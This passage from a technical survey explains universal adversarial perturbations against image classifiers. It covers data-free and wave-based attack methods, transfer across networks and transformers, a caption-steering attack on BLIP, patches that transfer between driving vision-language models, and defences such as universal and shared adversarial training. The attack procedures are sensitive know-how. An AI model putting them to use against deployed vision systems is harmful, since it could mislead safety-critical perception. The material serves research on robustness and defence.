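
The success of attacks that use no images suggests that a network's weights largely determine its universal perturbations. The weights are the same for every image, so a direction that they amplify strongly is likely to matter for most images. This would also explain why other attacks need only a few images. Weng and colleagues trained perturbations for ResNet-50 on as few as 100 images with little loss of effectiveness, and concluded that universal perturbations depend more on the network's architecture than on the data.

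Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, look for these directions in the weights directly. ReLU units and max pooling never increase the distance between two inputs, so only the weight matrices can amplify a perturbation. The total amplification is at most the product of the largest singular values of these matrices. Yan and Tian therefore compute the top right singular vector v_k of each layer's weight matrix. Then they look for the δ that maximizes

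|δ₁·v₁| + |δ₂·v₂| + … + |δ_K·v_K|,

where δ_k is the perturbation as it arrives at layer k. They report that the success rate fell by only 4% when the attacker knew half of the linear layers.

The product is only an upper limit, because the direction that one layer amplifies most may come out as a direction that the next layer barely amplifies. Suppose the first weight matrix multiplies the two entries by 3 and 2, and the second multiplies them by 1 and 4. The bound is 12, but the best perturbation of length 1 is (0, 1), which the two layers together amplify by 8. The sum above is largest at (0.45, 0.89), which they amplify by 7.3. This is close to the best direction for the whole network, but a single layer's top singular vector is not guaranteed to be close. Yan and Tian's formula for passing the perturbation from layer to layer also leaves out the ReLU units. Taken literally, it treats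 the network as one large matrix, with the same Jacobian at zero as at any photograph.

The evidence for the shared-normals explanation is encouraging but indirect. A perturbation can be almost perpendicular to the normals and still cross flat boundaries, so a data-free perturbation could work even if it lies mostly outside the directions the normals share. A direct test would measure how much of its length lies in the span of the first singular vectors of N.

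The dominant labels are a greater difficulty. "Brain coral" is unlikely to be the nearest rival class for 90% of photographs, so a perturbation that gives them all that label must push many of them across boundaries that are not in N, which covers only the nearest ones. This is closer to the linear example in which adding a multiple of one class's weight vector raises that class's score for every image.

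The weights also come from training on photographs, and class impressions show that the weights hold a good deal of information about those photographs. Images may therefore have helped create the shared directions, even though an attacker needs none.

### The strongest data-free methods

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *TRM-UAP*, increase the ratio of positive to negative activations in the early convolutional layers. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, instead present PSP-UAP, which takes its training images from the perturbation itself. They noticed that a network may label a whole perturbation "safe" but label crops of it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot".

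1. Add random noise to the current perturbation, then cut out 10 random regions and enlarge them to full size.
2. Rotate, rescale or shuffle the blocks of each region.
3. Give more weight to the regions whose output the perturbation changes least.
4. Change the perturbation to raise the activations of the convolutional layers on these regions, with the perturbation added.

The table compares fooling rates for perturbations with an ∞-norm of 10 out of 255. The last column is for SGA, a 2023 method that averages gradients over batches of ImageNet photographs. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025), which proposes a newer image-based method, calls SGA the best earlier method.

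| Network | Jigsaw images | TRM-UAP | PSP-UAP | SGA, with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 91% | 94% | 92% | 97% |
| VGG-16 | 89% | 94% | 96% | 98% |
| VGG-19 | 87% | 91% | 95% | 98% |
| ResNet-152 | 65% | 67% | 86% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 88% | 85% | 81% | 92% |
| Average | 84% | 86% | 90% | 96% |

PSP-UAP is ahead mainly because of ResNet-152, where earlier data-free methods were weak, and it does worse than the jigsaws on GoogLeNet. Lee and colleagues chose its settings using ImageNet training photographs, some separately for each network, so an attacker with no images at all might do somewhat worse. All five networks date from 2015 or earlier. Lee and colleagues also report 65% for Inception-v3, 78% for ResNet-50, 86% for DenseNet-121 and 90% for MobileNet-v3, but these are convolutional too. Yan and Tian's argument doesn't cover standard vision transformers either, because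 self-attention, their central operation, can increase the distance between two inputs.

An attacker can even make a universal perturbation without using the network. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2021 that adding a checkerboard lowered the average accuracy of eight ImageNet networks to 25%, while uniform random noise left it at 67%. But they allowed pixel values to change by up to about 25 out of 255, two and a half times the usual limit. Fourier patterns, which are images of a single regular wave, can also be made without photographs.

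## What do the shared directions look like, and do they carry over to other networks?

In convolutional networks, the shared directions look like regular waves and repeated edges, and they partly carry over to other networks. A universal perturbation computed on one ImageNet network by the 2016 algorithm fools another on about half of images, compared with about 10% for random noise. The class it pushes images towards carries over much less. There is less evidence for vision transformers, and it comes mostly from other kinds of attack.

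### Why convolutions respond to waves

A convolutional layer slides a small filter over the image, so it treats every position alike. Suppose a row of four pixels has its ends joined, and a filter subtracts from each pixel its left neighbour. A uniform row gives zeros. The alternating row (1, −1, 1, −1) gives (2, −2, 2, −2), the same pattern doubled. The slower wave (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (1, −1, −1, 1), the same wave shifted and √2 times as large. The filter never changes a wave's frequency, so the waves are its singular vectors, and its singular values are 0, 2 and √2.

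A second layer then sums each pixel and its left neighbour. It doubles the uniform row, reduces the alternating row to zero and scales the slower wave by √2. Both layers have the same singular vectors, so their factors multiply. Together they scale the uniform and alternating rows by 0 and the slower wave by 2, so they respond only to the middle frequency.

Tsuzuku and Sato's *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) proves the general version for images with several colours. If a stack of linear convolutional layers keeps the image's resolution, each of its right singular vectors is a single wave with its own weight for each colour. The result still holds with normalization layers and skip connections. A layer that lowers the resolution combines a few waves, because some waves look the same on a coarser grid. For example, the uniform and alternating rows look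 the same when only every second pixel is kept.

The proofs assume that the image wraps around at its edges, and they don't cover ReLU units or max pooling, so they only suggest where to look for shared directions in real networks.

### An attack that tunes only a frequency

Tsuzuku and Sato's attack adds the same wave to all three colours of every image. The attacker chooses only the wave's horizontal and vertical frequencies. There are about 25,000 such waves on a 224 by 224 grid, so the attacker can try each one on a batch of images and keep the one that changes the most labels. This requires only predicted labels, not gradients or class scores. Small filters respond similarly to similar frequencies, so a smarter search could skip most of the waves.

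They used the same wave on four ImageNet networks, choosing the one with the highest average fooling rate. They also tried the sign of the wave, which turns smooth stripes into sharp ones and changes every pixel by the full amount allowed. For each network, the comparison row gives the best of the perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2016.

| Perturbation | ∞-norm limit | GoogLeNet | ResNet50 | VGG16 | DenseNet |
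|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 10 | 8% | 9% | 12% | 10% |
| One wave | 10 | 35% | 39% | 50% | 37% |
| Sign of a wave | 10 | 44% | 40% | 53% | 40% |
| Best 2016 perturbation | 10 | 46% | 50% | 65% | 56% |
| Random noise | 20 | 15% | 16% | 20% | 17% |
| One wave | 20 | 62% | 69% | 76% | 64% |
| Sign of a wave | 20 | 74% | 67% | 79% | 63% |

Tsuzuku and Sato call the wave comparable to the 2016 perturbations, but the sign of the wave had a fooling rate 1 to 17 percentage points lower. The 2016 perturbations were also at a disadvantage, because they were tested on networks other than the ones they were computed from. When the 2016 perturbation computed from GoogLeNet was tested on GoogLeNet itself, it fooled the network on 79% of images.

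On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 10 and a separate wave for each network, the fooling rate was between 51% and 82% for four convolutional networks, compared with 5–8% for random noise. On handwritten digits, even with a limit of 30, the waves changed fewer than 1% of the labels for three of the four networks. They changed 90% of the labels for the fourth, a Wide-ResNet, but random noise changed 56%.

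Two controls test whether waves are special. Changing a single pixel by the full range fooled almost no images. This is a fair comparison on CIFAR-10, where the two kinds of change have similar 2-norms, but on ImageNet a wave with a limit of 20 has at least 12 times the 2-norm of a one-pixel change. A network with two fully connected hidden layers and no convolutions is a better control. In most cases it was not especially sensitive to any frequency, which supports the explanation that convolution makes networks sensitive to particular frequencies, although this control covered only small images.

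Tsuzuku and Sato also decomposed the 2016 perturbations for six networks into waves. These perturbations, like the networks' sensitivity, were concentrated at low and middle frequencies. Weng and colleagues, citing other work, instead attribute the success of universal attacks to the networks' sensitivity to high frequencies. The two groups may partly be using "high" differently, since photographs consist mostly of low frequencies and a middle frequency is high by comparison.

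### What symmetry implies for the boundary normals

The argument from linear layers concerns the network's response, but symmetry gives the same waves for the normal matrix N without assuming linearity. Suppose that shifting a photograph never changes its label and that photographs are equally likely in every position. Shifting a photograph then shifts its boundary normal by the same amount, so all shifted versions of a normal are equally likely. The average outer product of the normals, whose eigenvectors are the left singular vectors of N, is therefore unchanged by shifts. Such a matrix acts as a convolution, so its eigenvectors can be taken to be waves.

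Under the same assumptions, the average normal has no component along any wave except a uniform colour. Shifting a wave by half a wavelength turns it into its negative, so for every normal that points along a wave, another points the opposite way, and the two cancel in the average. This would explain why the sum of single-image attacks fooled so few images on CaffeNet.

A wave and its negative must also fool equally many images, so under the flat model neither could fool more than half. The waves in the table that fool 60–79% of images must therefore cross curved boundaries or boundaries other than the nearest. The symmetry also fits the "frog" stripes of Jetley and colleagues, because subtracting stripes is the same as adding shifted stripes.

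Real networks and photographs only roughly meet these assumptions. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, and Weng and colleagues observed that their perturbations had a uniform texture in the middle and a more object-like texture near the border.

### Edges in the Jacobian singular vectors

The singular vectors of a hidden layer's Jacobian, which change that layer's output most, also show repeated, edge-like patterns. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* compares them with images from a 2017 study of feature visualization, which searched for the input that most activates a given unit. Several of the perturbations closely resemble the images for GoogLeNet's first layer, which detects edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the attack ruins the network's edge detection by covering the photograph with false edges.

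The resemblance is weaker evidence than it appears that false edges change the label. Both methods look for inputs that strongly activate an early layer, so they should give similar pictures whether or not false edges are the cause. Waves and edges also overlap, because the power method used to compute the singular vectors takes signs in every round, which turns a wave into parallel stripes with sharp edges.

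### Why so many images get the same label

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph of the 1,000 classes to show how GoogLeNet's universal perturbation changes the labels of images. An arrow from class i to class j means that the network labels most images of class i as j once the perturbation is added. The graph consisted of separate pieces, and within each piece nearly all the arrows pointed to one label. The algorithm that computed the perturbation did not target any particular class.

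Zhang and colleagues' test with random noise was evidence against the 2016 explanation that these dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of images. A class can become dominant without a large region. Suppose a linear classifier has three classes, A, B and C, and adding a vector v raises their scores by 0, 1 and 3. An image with scores (5, 4.5, 0) has the label A. Adding v gives (5, 5.5, 3), which changes the label to B, and adding 3v gives (5, 7.5, 9), which changes it to C. A large enough multiple of v moves every image into C, however small C's region is, because v raises C's score the most.

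So a geometric account can predict dominant labels if it includes all the class scores, but the 2017 theorems and the normal matrix cover only the nearest boundary, which in the example was the one with B.

In the example, subtracting a large multiple of v sends every image to A, not C. Redrawing the 2016 graph for −v would show whether the labels in a real network also change with the sign or, as the curved account predicts, are the same for both signs.

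### Transfer between convolutional networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each of their six perturbations on the other five networks. The rows of the table give the network on which they computed the perturbation, and the columns give the network they attacked. Each perturbation has an ∞-norm of at most 10.

| Computed on | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Average on the other five |
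|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 71.8% | 48.4% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% | 50.4% |
| CaffeNet | 74.0% | 93.3% | 47.7% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 46.2% | 43.8% | 78.9% | 39.2% | 39.8% | 45.5% | 42.9% |
| VGG-16 | 63.4% | 55.8% | 56.5% | 78.3% | 73.1% | 63.4% | 62.4% |
| VGG-19 | 64.0% | 57.2% | 53.6% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 58.0% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 47.0% | 45.5% | 84.0% | 47.1% |

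The VGG-19 perturbation fools every other network on more than 53% of images, and the VGG-16 perturbation fools every other network on at least 55.8%. For several other pairs of networks, the fooling rate is close to 40%. Transfer is strongest between networks of similar design, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19.

The Jacobian singular vectors also transfer, and a vector from another network sometimes fools a network more often than its own vector does. The vector computed on VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images, while VGG-16's own vector fooled it on 52%. On ResNet50, the rates were 47% for VGG-19's vector and 44% for its own. This is possible because the method maximizes the change in a hidden layer, not the fooling rate. The vector from ResNet50 transferred worst, fooling VGG-16 on 39% of images and VGG-19 on 38%.

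Perturbations from newer methods transfer better, but how well depends heavily on the loss function. Weng and colleagues computed perturbations on ResNet-50 and tested them on DenseNet-121, GoogLeNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-16. Perturbations optimized to make the class scores with and without them as different as possible fooled these networks on 71% of images on average. Those optimized to raise the activations in all layers averaged only 35%, although they fooled ResNet-50 itself on 78%. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, the 2016 algorithm's perturbation for AlexNet fooled ResNet-152 on only 22% of images, while the paper's new method reached 39%.

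The ability to push images into a chosen class transfers much less well than the ability to change their labels. Weng and colleagues also trained perturbations to push images into one of eight target classes. On ResNet-50, 77% of images received the target label. The same perturbations changed 49% of labels on DenseNet-121 but only 18% to the target, and 39% on GoogLeNet but under 3% to the target. On every network outside the VGG family, the perturbations computed on VGG-19 changed 36–45% of labels but sent about 1% of images or fewer to the target. So mostly a general disturbance carries over, rather than the features of a particular class.

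### Do networks share a subspace?

In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed the transfer of perturbations between networks to the subspace in which the decision boundary curves towards most images. They computed this subspace for two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NiN, and compared the two subspaces by their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to those already found. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of AᵀB, where the columns of A and B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. For two planes in three dimensions that meet at a right angle, the cosines are 1 and 0, because the planes share a line and their remaining directions are perpendicular.

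The first few angles between the LeNet and NiN subspaces were very small, whereas the smallest angle between two random 50-dimensional subspaces of the 3,072-dimensional CIFAR-10 image space would be about 75 degrees. The two networks therefore share some directions, but the first few angles don't show how much of the rest they share.

For ImageNet networks, the evidence that these directions carry over is a set of pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a fixed direction from CaffeNet's subspace and drew cross-sections of VGG-16's boundary along it, using cross-sections along random directions as a baseline. In most of the cross-sections along the CaffeNet direction, the boundary curved towards the image. They didn't report how often vectors from CaffeNet's subspace fool VGG-16.

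If the curved subspaces of two networks partly overlapped, perturbations would partly transfer between them. Suppose each subspace has 100 dimensions, of which 20 are common to both. A random vector from one subspace typically has a fifth of its squared length in the common part, so its component there is about 45% as long as the full vector. If the rest of the vector has no effect on the other network, the full vector has the same effect there as that shorter component alone.

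However, overlap alone can't explain the table, because overlap between two subspaces of equal dimension is symmetric and transfer isn't. VGG-16's perturbation fools GoogLeNet on 56.5% of images, while GoogLeNet's fools VGG-16 on only 39.2%, although each network is about equally vulnerable to its own perturbation. Perhaps the VGG perturbations have more of their length in the shared part. The effect of the loss function also suggests that overlap isn't the whole explanation, since the ResNet-50 perturbations that differed so much in transfer all came from the same network.

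Other causes could produce the shared directions or add to transfer. All six networks are convolutional, and Tsuzuku and Sato chose a single wave for four networks that worked on each of them. If the shared directions are waves, a perturbation could transfer between two networks just because they are sensitive to similar frequencies. The networks also learned from the same photographs, and Khrulkov and Oseledets propose that all networks learn to detect edges, whatever their design. Under Goodfellow's linear hypothesis, which Tsuzuku and Sato build on, perturbations transfer because different networks learn similar functions. The existing tests vary the networks but not the training photographs, so they can't separate these explanations.

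### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often of 16 by 16 pixels, and multiplies each by the same matrix. This is a convolution that moves 16 pixels at a time, so by Tsuzuku and Sato's argument its singular vectors can combine 256 waves, enough to build any pattern within a patch. The argument therefore shows only that the pattern repeats from patch to patch, and it doesn't cover the attention layers that follow.

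Few studies compare truly universal perturbations on transformers with those on convolutional networks. In tests by Kuvshinova and colleagues, the dense singular-vector attack fooled two transformers at rates within the range for the convolutional networks. The 2025 paper on dynamic maximin optimization also computed universal perturbations on a vision transformer, and reports that its method fooled every convolutional network tested more often than three earlier methods did.

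Results for attacks computed separately for each image suggest that transfer between two networks depends on which one the attack was made on. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), six such attacks made on the transformer ViT-B/16 fooled Inception-v3 at rates of 67–80%, but attacks made on Inception-v3 fooled ViT-B/16 much less often.

Transformers also differ widely in how easily they are fooled. *NAT* (2025) tests generators, which are networks that produce a perturbation for each input image, on 41 networks. Across 20 of the generators, the fooling rate was 16–35% on MViT but 67–91% on MobileViT. Conformer mixes convolutions with attention, as MobileViT does, but its rate was only 25–46%. In *Vision Transformers* (2025), visible patches designed for convolutional networks fooled four transformer variants at rates from 40% to over 99%. The study links this spread to differences in pre-training.

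None of the studies described so far measured the singular values of a transformer's boundary normals. The 2016 study measured CaffeNet's, and the 2026 study by Liu and colleagues included a transformer but decomposed each image's perturbation separately. It is therefore unclear from these studies whether a transformer's normals are as correlated as CaffeNet's. Testing this would require only a per-image attack such as DeepFool and a singular value decomposition.

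### Image captioning

Universal attacks also work on image-captioning models. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) attacked BLIP, a transformer-based model, with one fixed change to seven patches, about 1.2% of the image. It used 20 photographs to find the patch positions that most often received the most attention, then adjusted the pixels until BLIP produced a caption containing a chosen word. The overall success rate was 94–96%.

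For harmless words, the rate rose with the number of patches. With three patches, "pillow" appeared in the captions of 76% of images and "dough" in 24%. With seven, the rates were 98% and 86%. Parekh says the harmless words don't occur in the captions BLIP learned from, but one of them, "bottle", is an object category in that dataset. Each test set had only 50 images, so one image changes a rate by two percentage points.

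The attack does not have to keep its pixel changes small, so it is closer to the sparse singular-vector attack than to the perturbations of 2016. It shows that one fixed change can control a transformer's output on most images, but it gives little evidence about whether small shared directions exist.

Image-text models may also share weaknesses because they reuse the same image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers for the language model. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested printed patches on three such models in simulated road scenes. Patches made for one model kept 73–91% of their effect on another. They attribute this to the CLIP encoder that two of the models are said to share, but they also list a different encoder, Qwen-VL, for one of those two. A shared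 encoder would explain transfer more simply than common geometry, because both models would contain the same network under attack.

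## How do universal perturbations fare on networks trained to be robust?

Universal perturbations of the usual size fool far fewer images on networks trained to be robust. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues found in *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) that, with an ∞-norm limit of 10 out of 255, an ordinary ResNet-101 classifies only 7% of perturbed ImageNet photographs correctly, while one trained on such perturbations classifies 74% correctly. Training against attacks computed separately for each image also gives a lot of protection against universal ones. Robust training may move the decision boundary farther from the images or make its normals agree less, and most experiments can't distinguish these two explanations.

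### Farther boundaries or less agreement

Near a flat boundary, a perturbation v changes the label when its component along the normal is at least ‖r(x)‖, the distance from the image x to the boundary. Training can therefore protect against v by increasing this distance. It can also make the normals for different images less aligned, so that no short v has a large component along many of them.

In the invented example with the shared vector c, every normal has a cosine of 0.1 with c and every image lies 52 from its boundary. The table compares a defence that doubles these distances with one that halves the cosines, and shows how similar the two look to an attacker.

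| | No defence | Distances doubled | Cosines halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the boundary | 52 | 104 | 52 |
| Cosine between c and the normals | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Push along c that reaches the boundary | 520 | 1,040 | 1,040 |
| Push divided by distance | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Largest singular value for 10,000 normals | about 10 | about 10 | about 5 |

The lengths ‖r(x)‖ and the spectrum of the normal matrix distinguish the two defences, but the fooling rate of a push along c doesn't, because both defences force the attacker to double the length of the push. Moving the boundaries farther from the inputs doesn't change the spectrum, since every column of the matrix has length 1.

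The spectrum also ignores signs, so the length of the average normal is worth measuring too.

The ratio in the fourth row is a substitute that takes less computation, because it needs only a per-image attack and a universal one. It is less reliable because a perturbation may cross a curved boundary sooner than a flat one, so a change in curvature could change the ratio even if the normals stayed the same.

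### Retraining on a pool of ten perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried a simple defence in 2016. They computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F and trained the network for five more epochs (passes through the training images), adding one of the ten, chosen at random, to each image with probability 0.5. They scaled the perturbation for each image to the smallest size that fooled the network, because this overfitted less than adding the same vector to every image.

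A new universal perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, compared with 93.7% before retraining. A second round, with ten new perturbations and five more epochs, gave a rate of 80.0%, and further rounds did not bring it below 76.2%. The error rate on clean images rose slightly.

Most directions in the curved subspace fool the network, and ten vectors cover little of that subspace, which would explain this failure. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, suggest that the network overfits to a set of perturbations that stays fixed during training. The two explanations are compatible.

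Mummadi and colleagues also reran the 2016 defence on a ResNet20 for CIFAR-10, along with a method by Perolat and colleagues that adds new universal perturbations to the pool during training. Both gave a worse combination of clean accuracy and robustness than ordinary adversarial training, in which every image in every batch gets a new perturbation. They also took 3,118 and 3,840 seconds per epoch, compared with 189, because they had to run the 2016 algorithm to fill the pool.

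### Universal adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues update a single perturbation δ while the network learns. They treat the defence as a game between the weights w and δ:

min over w, max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, of (1/N) · [ l(w, x₁ + δ) + … + l(w, x_N + δ) ],

where l is the training loss. Standard adversarial training puts the maximum inside the sum, so that each image gets its own worst perturbation. Here all N images share one.

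For each batch of images, the algorithm takes four steps.

1. Add the current δ to every image in the batch and compute the loss.
2. Change the weights by one step that lowers the loss.
3. Compute the average gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and add ε times the sign of this gradient to δ.
4. Clip δ to the limit and keep it for the next batch.

If δ starts at zero, its entries can only be −ε, 0 or ε, because the steps have size ε. An entry can go from ε to −ε within two batches. This matters because Mummadi and colleagues doubted that a perturbation updated in this way could keep up with the changing weights. The drawback is that δ depends mainly on the last few batches, and Shafahi and colleagues describe it as universal for a batch.

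Ordinary training takes one backward pass through the network per batch, and universal adversarial training takes two. Per-image adversarial training with a seven-step attack takes eight, so it requires about four times as much computation as the universal version. A variant of the universal method computes the gradients for both the weights and δ in a single backward pass, so it adds almost no computation to ordinary training.

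Shafahi and colleagues tested the method on a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 with an ∞-norm limit of 8. They attacked each network by gradient ascent on one shared perturbation, capping each image's loss so that a few images with huge losses could not dominate the average. The per-image attack in the last column was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small FGSM steps and clips the result to the limit. All numbers are accuracies.

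| Training | Clean images | Universal perturbation | Separate perturbation for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Per-image, one step (FGSM) | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| Per-image, seven steps (PGD) | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |

Universal training gave the highest accuracy under a universal attack and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 2 points, compared with 8 points for PGD training. A variant of universal training that needs less computation had the same clean accuracy but only 86.1% accuracy under the universal attack.

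The network in the FGSM row classified 95.2% of images correctly under FGSM, more than on clean images, but none under PGD. Testing only with a weak attack can therefore make a network look robust when it is not.

The last row of the table may mean that the normals agree less, but a greater distance to the boundary could also explain it. Per-image attacks still lower the universally trained network's accuracy by 76 points, whereas a universal perturbation of the same size lowers it by fewer than 2. The per-image test shows only whether there is a boundary within 8 of the image. Suppose that training moved the typical boundary from a distance of 1 to a distance of 6, and that a universal perturbation had to be five times as long as a per-image one both before and after training. The universal attack would then need a size of 30 instead of 5 and would fail at 8, while per-image attacks would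 still succeed.

On ImageNet, where Shafahi and colleagues used a limit of 10, AlexNet's clean accuracy fell by more, from 56.4% to 49.5%, while its accuracy under attack rose from 3.9% to 42.0%. The variant that takes less computation did worse, with 48.4% on clean images and 28.3% under attack. For ResNet-101, accuracy under attack rose from 7.23% to 74.43%. Shafahi and colleagues don't give the trained ResNet-101's clean accuracy, so the loss is unknown. An ordinary ResNet-152 in the same paper has a clean accuracy of 76.8%. If the two designs are about equally accurate, the loss would be much smaller than AlexNet's.

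### Robust accuracy is not a fooling rate

These results are accuracies, while most of the literature on universal perturbations reports fooling rates. Shafahi and colleagues prefer accuracy because the fooling rate also counts images whose wrong label the perturbation corrects.

When a paper reports accuracy on both clean and perturbed images, one can bound the fooling rate, the fraction of images whose predicted label changes. If the accuracies are a and b respectively, the fooling rate is at least |a − b|. It is at most 2 − a − b, because at least a + b − 1 of the images are classified correctly both times and so keep their label.

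This puts the fooling rate between 1.7% and 14.7% for the universally trained CIFAR-10 network and between 86.0% and 95.6% for the ordinary one. For the universally trained AlexNet, the lower limit is 7.5% and the formula gives no useful upper limit. Even if the perturbation never corrected a wrong label, the rate could be as high as 58%, because the network misclassifies half of the clean images and the perturbation may change one wrong label to another. This AlexNet's 42% accuracy on perturbed images therefore can't be compared with another network's fooling rate. For the trained ResNet-101, even the lower limit is unknown.

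Mummadi and colleagues use a third measure, the smallest ∞-norm at which a universal perturbation brings the error rate, including errors on clean images, to 75%. A network with 22% clean error needs another 53 points to get there, while one with 43% needs only 32. Losing clean accuracy therefore already lowers a defence's score. The measured norm is an upper limit on the true minimum, because a better attack might reach 75% with a smaller perturbation.

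### Shared adversarial training

Per-image adversarial training protects against universal perturbations because separate perturbations for each image can fool a network at least as well as one shared perturbation can. Mummadi and colleagues reason that such training is wasteful if only universal attacks matter, since it also targets weaknesses that images don't share.

They split each batch into groups of s images, which they call heaps, and compute one perturbation per heap with PGD. Let R_s be the average loss when the attacker does this as well as possible. Then

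R₁ ≥ R₂ ≥ R₄ ≥ … ≥ the loss under the best universal perturbation ≥ the loss on clean images.

The steps in the first part of the chain hold because each half of a heap could use the whole heap's perturbation, and may do better with its own. The last step holds because zero is an allowed perturbation. R₁ is the loss in standard adversarial training. Larger heaps give a tighter upper bound on the universal loss in the same computing time.

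Suppose two images have two pixels each, their loss gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −2), and each pixel can change by at most 1. Separate attacks use (1, 1) and (1, −1) and raise each loss by 3. A shared attack follows the average gradient, (1, 0), so it changes only the first pixel and raises each loss by 1. Training on the shared attack makes the network more robust only to changes in the first pixel, where the gradients agree.

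In this linear picture, the gradients share the second pixel's direction but with opposite signs, and that direction would still produce a large singular value after training. Shared training could therefore succeed against fixed-sign perturbations without flattening the spectrum much.

The training loss is a weighted average of the losses on clean and perturbed images. Mummadi and colleagues varied the weight and the perturbation limit to get a range of trade-offs. The table shows some of these trade-offs for a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 and a wide ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes.

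| Images | Training | Clean accuracy | ∞-norm that causes 75% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.3% | 14.9 |
| | Per-image | 89.7% | 38.1 |
| | Heaps of 64 | 93.4% | 22.7 |
| | Heaps of 64 | 89.9% | 44.1 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Ordinary | 77.6% | 8.4 |
| | Per-image | 75.8% | 17.9 |
| | Per-image | 71.8% | 23.9 |
| | Heaps of 32 | 77.4% | 14.9 |
| | Heaps of 32 | 75.2% | 19.7 |
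| | Heaps of 32 | 72.7% | 25.6 |

On both datasets, shared training raised the required perturbation by at least 50% with almost no loss of accuracy, and tripled it with a loss of 3 to 5 points. Per-image training came surprisingly close, trailing at similar accuracy by about 6 on CIFAR-10 and only about 2 on ImageNet.

The ImageNet difference is smaller than the noise in the measurements. With heaps of 32 and equal weight on clean and perturbed images, raising the training limit from 6 to 8 lowered the required perturbation from 17.4 to 12.7, but raising the limit to 10 increased the required perturbation to 18.7. A stronger attack may also have been possible. The ordinary ResNet20 reached a 75% error rate only at a perturbation size of 14.9, while the ordinary wide ResNet of Shafahi and colleagues reached 91% at a size of 8. The networks differ, but probably not by enough to explain the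 whole gap.

Robust training also changed the perturbations. On ImageNet, the ordinary network gave almost all perturbed images the same wrong label, as GoogLeNet and VGG-16 had done in earlier studies. The defended networks gave much more varied labels, and no single class accounted for most images. On CIFAR-10, perturbations for the ordinary network looked like faint high-frequency noise. Those for the most strongly defended networks looked more like objects and hid the image so well that a person couldn't have classified it either. We can therefore learn little about small perturbations from the larger sizes in the table.

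### Two kinds of robustness on street scenes

Mummadi and colleagues measured per-image and universal robustness on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, using a network that labels every pixel. The attacker tried to make the network output the label map of one fixed scene, whatever the photograph showed, and succeeded when 95% of pixels matched. Both defences lowered the network's score on clean photographs (the overlap between predicted and true regions) from 49% to about 45%.

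The table shows the ∞-norm the attacker needed. The value of about 2.8 is 11 divided by four, since per-image training is reported to have raised robustness to per-image attacks fourfold, to 11.

| Training | Separate perturbation for each photograph | Universal perturbation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 2.8 | 19.9 | about 7 |
| Per-image | 11 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| Heaps of 5 | 5.9 | 111.7 | 19 |

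Per-image training raised the sizes of both per-image and universal attacks by a factor of three to four, so the ratio of universal to per-image size hardly changed. We would expect this if the boundaries had moved away from the photographs while the normals agreed as much as before. Shared training roughly doubled the size of a per-image attack but raised that of a universal attack more than fivefold. The ratio nearly tripled, which suggests that the directions leading to the target scene became less alike across photographs.

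Mummadi and colleagues attribute the difference to what each kind of perturbation can do. A per-image perturbation can erase the edges of the actual scene as well as add patterns of the target scene. A universal perturbation can only add patterns, because the attacker doesn't know where the edges will be. Shared training therefore teaches the network to resist added patterns but does little against erasure. In terms of normals, the added patterns are the part that photographs share, and the erased edges are the part specific to each photograph.

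The ratios are still only indirect evidence. All the sizes are upper limits, and they come from one network design and one target scene. The flat boundary model is also unreliable for a perturbation of 111.7, which is nearly half of the pixel range.

Without a target scene, the universal perturbation that caused 95% errors had a size of 8.5 for the ordinary network, 25 after per-image training and 47.8 after shared training. This is the same ranking as with a target scene, so the advantage of shared training didn't depend on the choice of target.

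### Penalizing the Jacobian

Another defence, Jacobian regularization, adds a penalty to the training loss for large derivatives of the class scores with respect to the pixels. It doesn't require computing any perturbations during training. *Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) reports that this made networks up to four times as robust to universal perturbations while maintaining performance on clean images. The paper also uses the norms of the Jacobians to derive upper bounds on how effective a universal perturbation can be.

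The linear approximation shows why such a bound exists. If J_i is the Jacobian at image i, a perturbation δ changes the scores at that image by about J_iδ. Stack the Jacobians of n images into one matrix with first singular value σ₁. Then

‖J₁δ‖² + … + ‖J_nδ‖² ≤ σ₁²‖δ‖² ≤ (‖J₁‖² + … + ‖J_n‖²)‖δ‖²,

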